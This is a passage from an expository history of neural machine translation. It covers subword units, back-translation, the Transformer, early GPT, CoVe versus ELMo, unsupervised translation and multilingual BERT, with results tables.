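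Attention can therefore help a network translate without producing a word alignment that a person would recognise. Koehn and Knowles suggest that the two differ partly because a network translating a verb may also need information from its subject and object. Each source vector also contains information about neighbouring words, so a network that puts weight on the wrong word may still be using information about the right one.

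### Subword units

Unknown words, which held back the attention network, were a problem for neural systems in general. These systems typically had vocabularies of 30,000 to 50,000 words, while the German half of one WMT corpus contained 1.75 million different words. German forms many of its words by joining shorter ones, as in "Abwasserbehandlungsanlage" (sewage treatment plant). In *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) examined 100 rare German words and found that 56 were compounds and 21 were names. A system could translate or copy most of them piece by piece.

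To find the pieces, they adapted byte pair encoding, a data compression method from 1994. The program splits every word into characters, then repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols into one symbol, as many times as the developer specifies. In one of their examples, the text contains "low" five times, "lower" twice, "newest" six times and "widest" three times. The pair "e" and "s" occurs nine times, so the program can start by forming "es". It then forms "est", marks it as a word ending, and forms "lo" and "low". After these five merges, it can write "lowest", which is not in the text, as "low" plus "est".

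For the German text, this reduced 1.75 million different words to 63,000 pieces and made the text only 12 per cent longer. Splitting it into single characters would have made it more than five times as long. Compared with a system that looked up rare words in a dictionary, byte pair encoding raised the BLEU score from 24.2 to 24.7 for English to German and from 22.8 to 24.1 for English to Russian. The gains were modest because rare words made up only about a tenth of the test, but Sennrich and colleagues suspected that BLEU understated the importance of these words, which often carry the main information in a sentence.

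Most large language models now split text into tokens with byte pair encoding or a closely related method. Researchers began using it in neural networks for translation, but it needs only a list of words and their frequencies, which can come from monolingual text. Google's similar method, wordpieces, came from work on Japanese and Korean speech recognition.

### Back-translation

Unlike phrase-based systems, the first neural systems had no separate language model and learned from sentence pairs alone. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Improving Neural Machine Translation Models with Monolingual Data*, proposed turning monolingual text into artificial sentence pairs. To improve English-to-German translation, they used a German-to-English system to translate German news sentences. They added the resulting pairs to the real parallel corpus and trained the English-to-German system on both.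 The English side contains the machine's mistakes, but the German side, which the network learns to produce, is text that people wrote.

The English-to-German experiment added 3.6 million artificial sentence pairs to 4.2 million real ones, and the score of a single system rose from 22.8 to 25.7. Adding German sentences with the English side left empty raised the score by only about 0.4 points. For Turkish to English, with 320,000 real pairs and 3.2 million artificial ones, the average gain was 2.7 points. Back-translating the English half of the existing Turkish corpus, without any new text, gave a gain of 1.7 points. Much of the benefit for this small corpus therefore came from varying the training examples.

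Another of their experiments compared human translations with back-translated ones. A system trained on news scored 25.5 on TED talks. Further training on about 200,000 sentences from TED talks, paired with back-translated English, raised this to 26.7, while the original sentence pairs raised it to 28.4. Back-translation thus gave about 40 per cent of the gain from the real pairs. It also still required real pairs, because Sennrich and colleagues had to train the reverse system on a parallel corpus.

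### Google's neural system

In 2016 Google built a neural replacement for its phrase-based translation service. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) describes a model with eight recurrent layers in the encoder and eight in the decoder, connected by attention, and a shared vocabulary of 32,000 wordpieces. A single model trained on the 36 million sentence pairs of the WMT English–French corpora scored 38.95 BLEU, almost 2 points above the best phrase-based system of 2014. Google's own corpora were a hundred to a thousand times larger.

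For the main evaluation, people fluent in both languages rated translations by the old system, the new system and human translators on a scale from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect). The sentences, 500 per direction, came from Wikipedia and news sites.

| Direction | Share of gap closed | Human | Neural | Phrase-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Spanish | 87% | 5.504 | 5.428 | 4.885 |
| French to English | 83% | 5.404 | 5.343 | 5.046 |
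| English to French | 64% | 5.496 | 5.295 | 4.932 |
| Spanish to English | 63% | 5.372 | 5.187 | 4.872 |
| Chinese to English | 60% | 4.636 | 4.263 | 3.694 |
| English to Chinese | 58% | 4.987 | 4.594 | 4.035 |

The percentages are the share of the gap between the old system and human translators that the new system closed. For English to French, that is (5.295 − 4.932) / (5.496 − 4.932) = 0.64. Wu and colleagues summarise the results as a 60 per cent reduction in translation errors, although the raters did not count errors. The improvement is clear in every direction, but the raters judged fairly simple sentences in isolation, so the test could not detect mistakes that depend on the rest of a document, such as a wrong pronoun.

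The experiments also exposed a weakness of BLEU. Training the network directly for a score similar to BLEU raised its English–French BLEU score from 40.35 to 41.16, but human ratings hardly changed (4.46 before and 4.44 after). Wu and colleagues therefore left this step out of the systems they tested on Google's own data.

Google's phrase-based system had used a language model trained on up to two trillion tokens of monolingual text. Wu and colleagues describe training its neural replacement only on sentence pairs. For a few years, the best translation systems relied more on parallel corpora than their predecessors had.

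### How much parallel text neural translation needed

Koehn and Knowles trained neural and phrase-based English-to-Spanish systems on different amounts of WMT data, from about 0.4 million to 385.7 million English words. With the smallest corpus, the neural system scored 1.6 and the phrase-based one 16.4. That neural system translated "A Republican strategy to counter the re-election of Obama" into fluent Spanish about a coordinating body and an announcement of self-determination. The two systems scored equally at about 15 million words. The neural system led 25.7 to 24.7 with 24.1 million words, and 31.1 to 28.4 with the full corpus.

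A language model trained on two billion words raised the phrase-based system's score on the full corpus to 30.4, still below the neural system's. The neural system could make up for its lack of monolingual text if it had enough sentence pairs, but it could hardly translate with too few.

The type of text mattered as well. In a second experiment, Koehn and Knowles trained German-to-English systems on a single kind of text and tested them on others. On legal texts, the neural system trained on medical documents scored 3.9, and the phrase-based one scored 10.2. Given the German for "Look around you", a neural system trained on software manuals and similar material produced "Switches to paused", and one trained on the Quran produced "Take heed of your own souls". The phrase-based systems often left unfamiliar words in German, so readers could at least see that something had gone wrong.

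Koehn and Knowles had used settings designed for large corpora. Sennrich and Zhang (2019), in *Revisiting Low-Resource Neural Machine Translation*, argued that these settings made neural translation look more dependent on data than it was. By their reading, the neural system in the earlier study needed more than 100 million words to overtake phrase-based translation, apparently because they compared it with the phrase-based system that used the large language model. In their own experiments, they adjusted the neural system to a small corpus of German and English TED talk transcripts.

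| Parallel corpus (English words) | Phrase-based | Neural, basic settings | Neural, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 15.87 | 0.00 | 16.57 |
| 3.2 million | 26.60 | 25.70 | 32.80 |

With 100,000 words of training text (about 5,000 sentence pairs), newer design features raised the neural system's score from 0 to 7.2. Reducing the subword vocabulary from about 14,000 pieces to 2,000 added another 4.9 points, since each piece then occurred more often in the training text. Randomly hiding more words and network units during training, which discourages memorisation, added about 3.5 points. Trained on about 90,000 sentence pairs, the tuned system also beat the phrase-based one at translating Korean into English, scoring 10.37 to 6.57.

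Tuning the neural systems removed most of the phrase-based systems' advantage on small corpora. Sennrich and Zhang gave neither kind of system extra monolingual text, so a phrase-based system with a large language model might still have won with the smallest corpus. More translated text was still valuable after tuning. The tuned German-to-English system scored about twice as high with 3.2 million words as with 100,000, and its 16.57 points with the smaller corpus still meant poor translations.

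## 2017 to 2018: the Transformer and the move to training on unlabelled text

Recurrent networks train slowly on graphics processors (GPUs) because each state depends on the one before, and GPUs are fast only when they can do many calculations at once. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) presented a translation network without recurrence, called the Transformer. It kept the encoder and decoder of earlier systems but used attention to pass information between words. A year later, OpenAI turned the decoder into GPT, a language model that learned from books instead of translations.

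### Self-attention

In Bahdanau and colleagues' network, attention connects each word of the translation with the words of the source. The Transformer also connects the words of a single text with each other, which is called self-attention. It multiplies each word's current vector by three tables of learned numbers to get three new vectors, called the query, the key and the value.

Take the word "it" in "We bought trout and ate it". To decide how much "trout" should contribute to a new vector for "it", the network computes the dot product of the query of "it" and the key of "trout", which means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results. It does the same for every other word, divides the scores by a constant and turns them into weights with the softmax function. The new vector for "it" is the average of all the values, weighted accordingly. The formula for all the words at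 once is

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

Q, K and V contain the queries, keys and values, with one row per word, and dₖ is the length of each query and key. The table shows the calculation for the example using invented vectors of four numbers, so √dₖ is 2. The words "we", "bought" and "and" are left out. The query for "it" is (2, 0, 1, 1).

| Word | Key | Dot product | Divided by 2 | Weight |
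|---|---|---|---|---|
| "trout" | (2, 1, 1, 1) | 6 | 3 | 0.787 |
| "ate" | (0, 3, 1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0.107 |
| "it" | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.107 |

Most of the new vector for "it" comes from "trout". A system translating into German needs this information because "Forelle" (trout) is feminine, so the pronoun has to be "sie". Without the division by 2, the weight of "trout" would be 0.965. Longer vectors tend to give larger dot products, which without scaling would push nearly all the weight onto one word. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that the network would then learn very slowly.

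Each layer runs this calculation eight times in parallel with different learned tables, so that one set of weights can link pronouns to the nouns they refer to, for example, while another links verbs to their objects. The encoder and decoder have six layers each. Self-attention ignores word order, so the network adds numbers that depend on each word's position to that word's vector. In the decoder, a mask gives later words a weight of zero so that the network has to learn to predict the next word of the human translation during training and cannot copy it. The decoder also applies attention to the encoder's output, much as Bahdanau and colleagues' network did.

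Self-attention computes a score for every pair of tokens, so the work grows with the square of the text's length. For n tokens and vectors of d numbers, a self-attention layer takes roughly n² × d operations and a recurrent layer n × d². With 30 tokens and vectors of 512 numbers, the recurrent layer takes about 17 times as many operations as the self-attention layer. Vaswani and colleagues point out that sentences in machine translation usually have fewer tokens than the vectors have numbers. The design therefore suited translation particularly well, and long documents less well.

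### The WMT 2014 experiments

Vaswani and colleagues trained the Transformer on the public WMT 2014 corpora, with about 4.5 million sentence pairs for English–German and 36 million for English–French. They estimated the amount of computation used in training from the running time and the speed of the processors, so those figures in the table are rough. An ensemble combines the predictions of several networks.

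| System | BLEU, German | BLEU, French | Cost, German (10¹⁸ operations) | Cost, French (10¹⁸ operations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's recurrent network (2016) | 24.6 | 39.92 | 23 | 140 |
| Convolutional network (2017) | 25.16 | 40.46 | 9.6 | 150 |
| Convolutional ensemble | 26.36 | 41.29 | 77 | 1,200 |
| Transformer, base | 27.3 | 38.1 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Transformer, big | 28.4 | 41.8 | 23 | 23 |

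The big model took 3.5 days to train on one machine with eight GPUs. For German, it used about as much computation as Google's recurrent network and scored almost 4 points higher. For French, it beat the best ensemble with about 2 per cent of the computation, although one passage of the paper gives its score as 41.0, which would put it slightly behind. The base model took 12 hours to train and beat every earlier system for German, but it scored lower than they did for French.

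The researchers also used BLEU to compare versions of the design. On a separate set of English–German sentences, the base model scored 25.8 with eight parallel sets of attention weights, 24.9 with one and 25.4 with 32. Cutting the number of layers from six to two lowered the score to 23.7. The researchers therefore used human translations both to train the model and to choose between designs.

"Attention Is All You Need" also reports results on one other task, finding the grammatical structure of English sentences. A Transformer with settings mostly carried over from translation scored 91.3 out of 100 when trained on 40,000 parsed sentences, and 92.7 with about 17 million additional sentences. The best specialised parser scored 93.3. This was early evidence that the design would work outside translation.

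### From translation system to language model

In January 2018, Liu, Saleh and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Wikipedia by Summarizing Long Sequences*, described a Transformer without an encoder. Two of the Transformer's inventors, Łukasz Kaiser and Noam Shazeer, were on the team. The task was to write the opening section of a Wikipedia article from the pages it cites and from web search results. The researchers joined the source text m, a separator δ and the article y into a single sequence:

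m₁ … mₙ δ y₁ … yₖ

They then trained the decoder as an ordinary language model, predicting every token from the ones before it, including the tokens of the source text. To write a new article, the program gives the network the source text and the separator, and the network continues from there. A sentence and its translation would fit the same format.

Removing the encoder almost halved the number of parameters. Liu and colleagues suspected that the encoder and decoder learn much of the same information when the input and output are in the same language. Having both makes more sense in translation, where each handles a different language.

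The measure was ROUGE-L, which, like BLEU, compares the output with a reference text. A recurrent network with attention scored 12.7, the full Transformer 34.2 and the decoder alone 33.6. But the decoder could use more source text. The full Transformer worked best with 500 to 1,000 tokens and could not learn from 2,000, while the decoder improved up to 4,000. A larger network and changes that saved memory raised the decoder's score to 38.8.

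*Unsupervised Pretraining for Sequence to Sequence Learning* (2016) had already noted that a decoder without its encoder essentially acts as a language model, and used pretrained language models to initialize both the encoder and decoder of a translation system.

OpenAI released the first GPT in June 2018. OpenAI's *Improving language understanding with unsupervised learning* (2018) calls it "a combination of two existing ideas: transformers and unsupervised pre-training". It was a 12-layer Transformer that predicted text from left to right, as *What do you learn from context?* (2019) describes. According to *GPT* (2018), a summary of the original paper, the pretraining text was BooksCorpus, a collection of more than 7,000 unpublished books. Training adjusted the parameters to maximise

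L = Σᵢ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁)

where uᵢ is a token of the books and k is the number of earlier tokens the model can use. With k = 2, this would be the objective of a trigram model like the one IBM used for dictation in the 1970s. GPT could use about 500. OpenAI then fine-tuned the model, which means training it further on labelled examples of a task such as answering questions. None of this required a parallel corpus.

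### The case for translation as the source

GPT's network nevertheless came from translation research. Balashov writes that machine translation produced landmark advances "in the space of three years", and that researchers in almost every other area of deep learning, including image and video generation, adopted them immediately. He quotes a 2020 remark by Koehn, which Koehn described as only slightly exaggerated, that young deep-learning researchers came to machine translation, "declared success, and moved to bigger and better things". Saphra and colleagues also credit machine translation with innovations that changed all of machine learning.

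The WMT experiments support Yamada's account of the Transformer's origin, and they suggest why translation was convenient to work on. It offered 36 million examples for a single language pair, compared with 40,000 parsed sentences or the 310,000 news summaries in one collection that Liu and colleagues describe. It also had a measure of success that was easy to compute and published scores to beat.

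This accounts for only one of the two ideas that OpenAI combined. Unsupervised pretraining came mainly from language modelling.

### Language models before the Transformer

Neural networks that predict the next word are older than the translation networks of 2013 and 2014. In 2003 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues in Montreal published a neural language model that learned a vector for each word while learning to predict the next word from the previous few. It predicted English text better than n-gram models. In 2010 Tomáš Mikolov and colleagues built a recurrent version and tested it on speech recognition.

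Dai and Le (2015), in *Semi-supervised Sequence Learning*, used such prediction to pretrain a recurrent network on unlabelled text before training it on labelled examples for other tasks. They also tried pretraining the network to encode a text as a vector and then reproduce the text from that vector. This second method came from translation. It adapted the sequence-to-sequence network that Le had developed with Sutskever and Vinyals, but used the same text as input and output, so it needed no translations.

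Both methods lowered the error rate in sorting newsgroup posts by topic, from 18.0 per cent without pretraining to 15.3 with next-word prediction and 15.6 with reproduction. Reproduction did not help in classifying short film reviews as positive or negative until Dai and Le added 7.9 million unlabelled reviews from Amazon, which reduced the error rate from 20.3 to 16.7 per cent. They stressed that unlabelled data could make up for a lack of labelled data and was much cheaper.

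Howard and Ruder (2018), in *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification*, developed the approach into a general recipe, ULMFiT. They pretrained a language model on 103 million words of Wikipedia, trained it further on text from the target task, and finally trained it to classify that text. With 100 labelled film reviews and 50,000 unlabelled ones, ULMFiT matched a network trained from scratch on 100 times as many labelled reviews. Pretraining and fine-tuning a language model thus worked before GPT, using a recurrent network without the Transformer or the attention mechanism from translation.

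### Attention outside translation

It is harder to say whether the Transformer itself would have appeared without translation. Alex Graves's handwriting network had used learned weights in 2013, a year before Bahdanau and colleagues. In October 2014, weeks after Bahdanau's paper, Graves and two colleagues at DeepMind described the Neural Turing Machine, a network with a separate memory. It compares a vector with every item in the memory and turns the similarities into weights with softmax, much as the Transformer compares queries with keys. That month, Jason Weston and colleagues at Facebook presented memory networks, which answer questions by finding relevant sentences in a store. The dates suggest that both groups began their work independently of the translation paper.

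Other examples are weaker evidence because they built on translation research. A 2015 version of memory networks learned soft weights over stored sentences, and its developers described it as an extension of Bahdanau and colleagues' method. *Show, Attend and Tell*, published the same year, used attention to choose parts of an image while writing each word of a caption. Its co-authors included Cho and Bengio, who had helped invent attention for translation.

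Self-attention had clearer roots outside translation. Vaswani and colleagues cite earlier uses in reading comprehension, summarisation and textual entailment (deciding whether one sentence follows from another). They credit Jakob Uszkoreit with proposing to replace recurrent networks with self-attention. A year earlier, he had co-written a paper on entailment that used attention without a recurrent network.

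Attention would therefore probably have appeared within a few years even if nobody had worked on translation. A design as effective as the Transformer might have taken longer, since developing it required comparing many versions. Researchers could have made these comparisons on language modelling, which also had large public datasets and a standard measure, perplexity. Balashov is right about where researchers developed these methods, but that does not show that they needed translations to do so.

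### Translation and language modelling compared as pretraining

In 2017 researchers still had good reason to consider translation for pretraining. Computer vision researchers routinely started from networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. McCann, Bradbury and colleagues (2017) suggested in *Learned in Translation* that translation data could serve the same purpose for language. They trained a recurrent network with attention to translate English into German, discarded the decoder and used the encoder's output vectors as additional input for other English tasks. They called the vectors CoVe, for "context vectors", because each word's vector depends on the sentence around it.

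They trained encoders on 30,000 image captions, about 210,000 sentences from TED talks, and roughly 7 million sentences from the web, news and European institutions, all with German translations. The table compares these encoders with random word vectors and with GloVe, a set of ready-made word vectors learned from monolingual text.

| Task | Random vectors | GloVe | GloVe and 30,000 pairs | GloVe and 210,000 pairs | GloVe and 7 million pairs |
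|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | 65.4 | 76.0 | 76.5 | 77.1 | 79.5 |
| Judging film reviews | 84.2 | 88.4 | 89.0 | 90.9 | 91.1 |
| Sorting questions into 50 types | 81.9 | 89.2 | 89.6 | 89.6 | 90.5 |
| Textual entailment | 82.3 | 87.7 | 87.3 | 87.5 | 87.9 |

The largest corpus gave the best result on all four tasks, though it also had the most varied text. But GloVe's monolingual vectors improved the scores more than the translation encoder did (on question answering, by 10.6 points compared with 3.5). The encoder also used GloVe vectors as its input, so CoVe did not test translation data alone.

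CoVe, which learned from translation, scored 88.1 on entailment, compared with 86.0 for skip-thought, which learns from unlabelled text by predicting neighbouring sentences. McCann and colleagues also mention earlier work by Felix Hill and others, in which translation encoders did better than monolingual ones at judging how similar sentences are in meaning.

Six months later, *Deep contextualized word representations* (Peters, Neumann and colleagues, 2018) introduced ELMo, which gets its word vectors from two recurrent language models. One predicts the next word and the other the previous word, so together they use the context on both sides. ELMo beat the best published score on all six tasks it was tested on, and did better than CoVe on every task where the two could be compared.

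| Test | CoVe | ELMo |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying the sense of a word | 64.7 | 69.0 |
| Identifying parts of speech | 93.3 | 97.3 |
| Rating film reviews on a five-point scale | 53.7 | 54.7 |
| Points gained in answering questions | 1.8 | 4.7 |

CoVe did worse at identifying word senses than a program that always picks the first sense in the dictionary, which scores 65.9. But comparing CoVe with ELMo is weak evidence about the two kinds of training data, because ELMo's network was much larger and learned from about 30 million sentences instead of 7 million. Their gains in question answering also come from different underlying systems.

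The comparison between ULMFiT and CoVe has a similar weakness. ULMFiT had lower error rates on film reviews (4.6 per cent, against 8.2 for CoVe) and on sorting questions into six types (3.6 per cent, against 4.2). But Howard and Ruder fine-tuned the whole network for each task, while CoVe's encoder stayed fixed. The amount of training text can hardly explain ULMFiT's lower error rates, because CoVe's 7 million sentence pairs contain about 140 million English words, assuming 20 words per sentence, which is more than ULMFiT's Wikipedia text.

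In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) removed most of these differences. They trained recurrent networks of similar size on the same WMT corpus of 5 million English–German sentence pairs. The translation network used both languages, and the language models used only the English. They then froze the networks and trained a small classifier to identify each word's part of speech from its vector. In a harder test, the classifier had to choose among 1,327 "supertags", which describe how a word combines with others in a sentence. The last two columns of the table give the results with only 1 per cent of the labelled examples.

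| Network | Parts of speech | Supertags | Parts of speech, 1% of labels | Supertags, 1% of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models in both directions | 96.6 | 92.6 | 94.0 | 83.0 |
| Translation encoder with attention | 96.0 | 92.2 | 92.9 | 81.2 |
| Forward language model | 94.7 | 84.0 | 92.1 | 74.3 |
| Untrained encoder | 93.8 | 85.4 | 74.5 | 62.0 |

The two-way language models were ahead in every column, but by less than a point when the classifier had all the labels. Even when trained on only 1 million English sentences, they scored 96.4 and 92.5, slightly higher than the translation encoder with 5 million pairs. Zhang and Bowman suggest that language models may have an advantage on such tests because they also make a prediction for every word.

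The forward language model, which works in the same direction as GPT, did worse than translation. It can use only the words that come before, while the translation encoder uses the words on both sides. This difference mattered so much that even an untrained two-way encoder beat the forward model on supertags when labels were plentiful. The experiment therefore supports two-way language modelling over translation for learning grammar, but it does not support next-word prediction in general. It also did not test meaning, where Hill and others had found translation encoders stronger.

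### Why unlabelled text won

The difference in quality was too small to decide between the two approaches, but unlabelled text was far easier to get. Peters and colleagues noted that the size of parallel corpora limited the translation approach. Howard and Ruder argued that language modelling, unlike translation, has data "in near-unlimited quantities" for most subjects and languages. Later surveys of reading comprehension systems gave the same explanation. *A Study of the Tasks and Models in Machine Reading Comprehension* (2020) attributes CoVe's limited effectiveness to the expense of its training corpora, and *Neural Machine Reading Comprehension* (2019) credits ELMo with avoiding the limited supply of parallel text.

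Language models could also adapt to a new task without translations. Howard and Ruder trained their model further on the film reviews it would later classify, and Peters and colleagues did the same with ELMo for most of their tasks. The further training raised ELMo's accuracy on entailment from 88.9 to 89.5 per cent. Adapting a translation encoder in this way would have required translating every review.

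In Zhang and Bowman's experiment, increasing the English text from 5 million to 15 million sentences raised the two-way language models' scores to 97.0 and 93.1, but increasing it again to 63 million brought no further improvement. Their networks were small, and a larger one might have learned more from the additional text. The Transformer made larger networks practical because it could process all the words of a training text at once.

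Parallel text could not have supplied enough training data for later models. CCMatrix, the largest of the mined collections described earlier, has 10.8 billion sentence pairs. At 20 tokens per sentence, that is about 430 billion tokens, counting both sides of each pair, or less than 3 per cent of the text used to train Llama 3.1 405B.

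## 2017 to 2022: translation and multilingual models without parallel text

Unlike GPT, translation systems still needed translations, and even back-translation required some real sentence pairs. In late 2017, two groups built neural systems that learned to translate without any sentence pairs. A year later, Google released a language model trained on separate texts in 104 languages. The model could learn a task in English and perform it in other languages.

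### Learning to translate from monolingual text

A few researchers had followed up Warren Weaver's codebreaking idea and tried to decipher languages statistically. Their methods worked only for short, simple sentences or very similar languages, according to *Unsupervised Machine Translation Using Monolingual Corpora Only* (Lample, Conneau and colleagues, 2017). Lample's group worked mainly at Facebook. A second group, based at the University of the Basque Country, published *Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation* (Artetxe, Labaka and colleagues, 2017). It included Kyunghyun Cho, one of the inventors of attention. The two groups' methods share three main steps.

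The first is to represent the words of both languages as vectors in one shared space. Word vectors form similar patterns in different languages. For example, "two" is close to "three" and far from "house", just as "deux" is close to "trois" and far from "maison". A program can therefore rotate the French vectors until they roughly line up with the English ones.

To find the right rotation, it needs a few words that it can already match. Artetxe and colleagues used numerals, which look the same in both languages. A later method does without them, as Marchisio, Duh and Koehn (2020) explain in *When Does Unsupervised Machine Translation Work?* For each word, the program lists its similarities to the other words of its own language, from highest to lowest. Suppose the list begins 0.91, 0.74, 0.40 for "two", 0.90, 0.75, 0.41 for "deux" and 0.62, 0.58, 0.57 for "maison". The program then provisionally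 matches "two" with "deux". From many such guesses it calculates the mappings W and V that maximise

Σ (xW) · (zV)

where the sum covers all matched pairs of an English vector x and a French vector z. It then makes a new dictionary from the words that are now closest to each other, recalculates the mappings and repeats. As with the EM algorithm for IBM's Model 1, poor first guesses can lead to good results. The dictionary that Lample and colleagues used was right for about 84 per cent of the French–English words tested and 77 per cent of the German–English ones.

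The second step, denoising, teaches the network to write proper sentences. The training program damages English and French sentences, and the network, which uses a single encoder for both languages, learns to restore them. Lample and colleagues dropped each word with a probability of 10 per cent and moved the others by up to three places. Without the damage, the network would learn only to copy its input. The damaged sentences also resemble word-for-word translations, which have their words in the wrong order.

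The third step is repeated back-translation. The system translates a French sentence into English, usually badly, and then learns to recover the original French from its own English. It does the same starting from English sentences. The artificial pairs it learns from get better as the system improves. Lample and colleagues show how the translation of one image caption, "une photo d'une rue bondée en ville", changed over three rounds.

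| Stage | English output |
|---|---|
| Word for word | a photo a street crowded in city |
| Round 1 | a picture of a street crowded in a city |
| Round 2 | a picture of a crowded city street |
| Round 3 | a picture of a crowded street in a city |
| Human translation | a view of a crowded city street |

Artetxe and colleagues measured what each step contributed on the WMT 2014 news test. The last two rows show the same network trained only on sentence pairs.

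| Training | French to English (BLEU) | German to English (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|
| Word-for-word replacement | 9.98 | 7.07 |
| Denoising only | 7.28 | 3.64 |
| Denoising and back-translation | 15.56 | 10.21 |
| Both, plus 100,000 sentence pairs | 21.81 | 15.24 |
| 100,000 sentence pairs only | 10.40 | 8.11 |
| All WMT sentence pairs only | 20.48 | 15.04 |

The last row makes the unsupervised system look closer to ordinary translation than it was. Artetxe and colleagues had restricted their network so that it could learn without sentence pairs, for example by keeping its word vectors fixed, and these restrictions lowered its scores when it did have pairs. From English to French, the unsupervised version scored about 15, the version trained on the full parallel corpus scored 19.89, and Google's system scored 38.95.

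Some of its mistakes show the limits of training on monolingual text. In one sentence the system translated "octobre" as "May" and the number 1,073 as 1,064. People write about October and May in much the same way, so the two months have similar vectors. Nothing in the French or English text alone shows which month is which, though a few sentence pairs would.

Scores rose quickly. Lample, Ott and colleagues (2018), in *Phrase-Based & Neural Unsupervised Machine Translation*, reported 28.1 for English to French. Artetxe's group revived the phrase table, but filled it without counting phrases in a parallel corpus. As Marchisio and colleagues describe it, the program calculates vectors for phrases as well as words and sets

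φ(f | e) = exp(cos(e, f) / τ) / Σ exp(cos(e, f′) / τ)

where τ is a constant and the sum covers the 100 phrases f′ closest to e. The phrase-based system then produces the first artificial pairs for a neural one. By 2019 this combination scored 33.6 for English to French. The Moses system that Sutskever and colleagues had tried to beat in 2014 scored 33.30 on the same test, with millions of sentence pairs. The scoring programs differed slightly, but unsupervised translation between these two languages had roughly caught up with ordinary phrase-based translation.

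*On Systematic Style Differences between Unsupervised and Supervised MT* (2021) compared unsupervised and supervised systems of similar quality and found that the unsupervised output read more naturally and varied more in structure. Supervised systems, trained on sentence pairs, learn to imitate translators, including their habit of staying close to the source.

Human translations still played a part in "unsupervised" translation. *Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation Initialized by Unsupervised Statistical Machine Translation* (2018) notes that researchers used them to test their systems and could not rule out that the monolingual text contained some. For Lample's first experiments, for example, the researchers built their monolingual text by taking the English sentences from half of the WMT sentence pairs and the French sentences from the other half. No sentence had its counterpart in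 the training data, but many were translations, and both halves came from the same parliaments, institutions and websites.

### Distant languages and mismatched text

French, German and English are related, share an alphabet and have huge parallel corpora, so translating between them did not require an unsupervised system. *When and Why is Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation Useless?* (Kim, Graça and Ney, 2020) tested a newer method on harder cases.

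| Into English from | Sentence pairs only (BLEU) | Pairs and back-translation (BLEU) | Unsupervised (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 39.5 | 43.6 | 23.8 |
| Russian | 29.1 | 30.8 | 12.0 |
| Chinese | 26.2 | 25.9 | 1.5 |
| Kazakh | 10.3 | 12.5 | 2.0 |
| Gujarati | 9.9 | 14.2 | 0.6 |

When translating from Chinese, the system often copied the Chinese characters into its "English" output. Copying satisfies the back-translation objective because a copied sentence is easy to turn back into the original.

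Kim and colleagues also tested how many sentence pairs a system needed to match the unsupervised one. With back-translation, 50,000 pairs were enough to beat the unsupervised system for German and English, although that system had learned from 100 million monolingual sentences in each language. For Russian, 20,000 pairs were enough to match it. Increasing the monolingual text from one million to 100 million German and English sentences raised the unsupervised system's score by only about 2 points.

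Subject matter was far more important. The German-to-English score fell from 23.3 to 11.5 when the English text was news and the German text came from the United Nations, and the score for Russian fell from 11.9 to 2.3. English to Chinese scored 15.1 with 1.7 million sentences per language of web news from similar years. It scored only 1.9 with 28.6 million sentences when the Chinese text came from older newspapers.

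Marchisio and colleagues reached the same conclusion with the phrase-based method, using United Nations documents. They first trained an ordinary system on the sentence pairs, then discarded the pairing, then took the two languages from different halves of the corpus, and finally replaced the English text with general web text.

| Training text | French to English (BLEU) | Russian to English (BLEU) |
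|---|---|---|
| UN sentence pairs | 29.9 | 26.9 |
| Same text, pairing discarded | 27.6 | 23.7 |
| Different halves of the UN corpus | 27.0 | 21.2 |
| UN text and English web text | 3.9 | 0.7 |

Discarding the pairing lowered the score by only 2 to 3 points, but the UN corpus is an ideal case because its two sides cover the same subjects in the same official style. The method needed two collections about the same things, but they did not have to be translations of each other. A French-to-English system trained on ordinary news in both languages scored 28.2.

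The results also depended partly on chance. When Marchisio and colleagues repeated the failed French experiment, the score rose from 3.9 to 17.4. Of ten attempts to match the word vectors, five produced a useless dictionary and five a tolerable one. The system scored 0.2 for Sinhala and 0.4 for Nepali, which have little parallel text and only poor monolingual text. The method thus worked worst for the languages it was meant to help. But Marchisio and colleagues noted that Facebook's mBART, a model pretrained on monolingual text in many languages, had produced the first good results for both.

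### Why multilingual BERT works across languages

Yamada's claim about large language models depends mainly on two areas, one of which is multilingual representation learning. The best-known early model, multilingual BERT, learned its representations without a parallel corpus. BERT, a Transformer encoder that Google released in 2018, is trained by masked language modelling, in which about 15 per cent of the tokens in a text are hidden and the network predicts them from the words on both sides. Google trained the multilingual version this way on Wikipedia in 104 languages.

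Researchers fine-tuned multilingual BERT on a task in English and then tested it on the same task in another language. *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?* (Pires, Schlinger and Garrette, 2019) found that this worked surprisingly well, even between languages with different scripts, but best between languages with similar grammar. The model's vectors could also be used to find translations. *Beto, Bentz, Becas* (Wu and Dredze, 2019) tested the model on five tasks in 39 languages and found it competitive with the best published methods on each task.

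One explanation was that the languages share some words. "Paris" and "DNA" appear with the same meaning in many Wikipedias, and might help a model align the rest of the vocabulary. Another explanation was that the Wikipedias cover the same subjects. Wu, Conneau and colleagues (2019) tested both in *Emerging Cross-lingual Structure in Pretrained Language Models* by training eight-layer models on English and one other language. They fine-tuned each model in English and tested it in French, Russian or Chinese. The table gives the average change in points from the standard model.

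| Change to the model or its text | Entailment | Finding names | Parsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text instead of Wikipedia for the other language | −1.4 | −6.2 | −2.5 |
| No shared vocabulary | −1.1 | −2.4 | −0.9 |
| Extra shared words from a dictionary | +1.8 | −0.5 | +0.3 |
| Separate first three layers | −3.4 | −5.3 | −2.8 |
| Separate first six layers | −22.6 | −38.7 | −17.8 |

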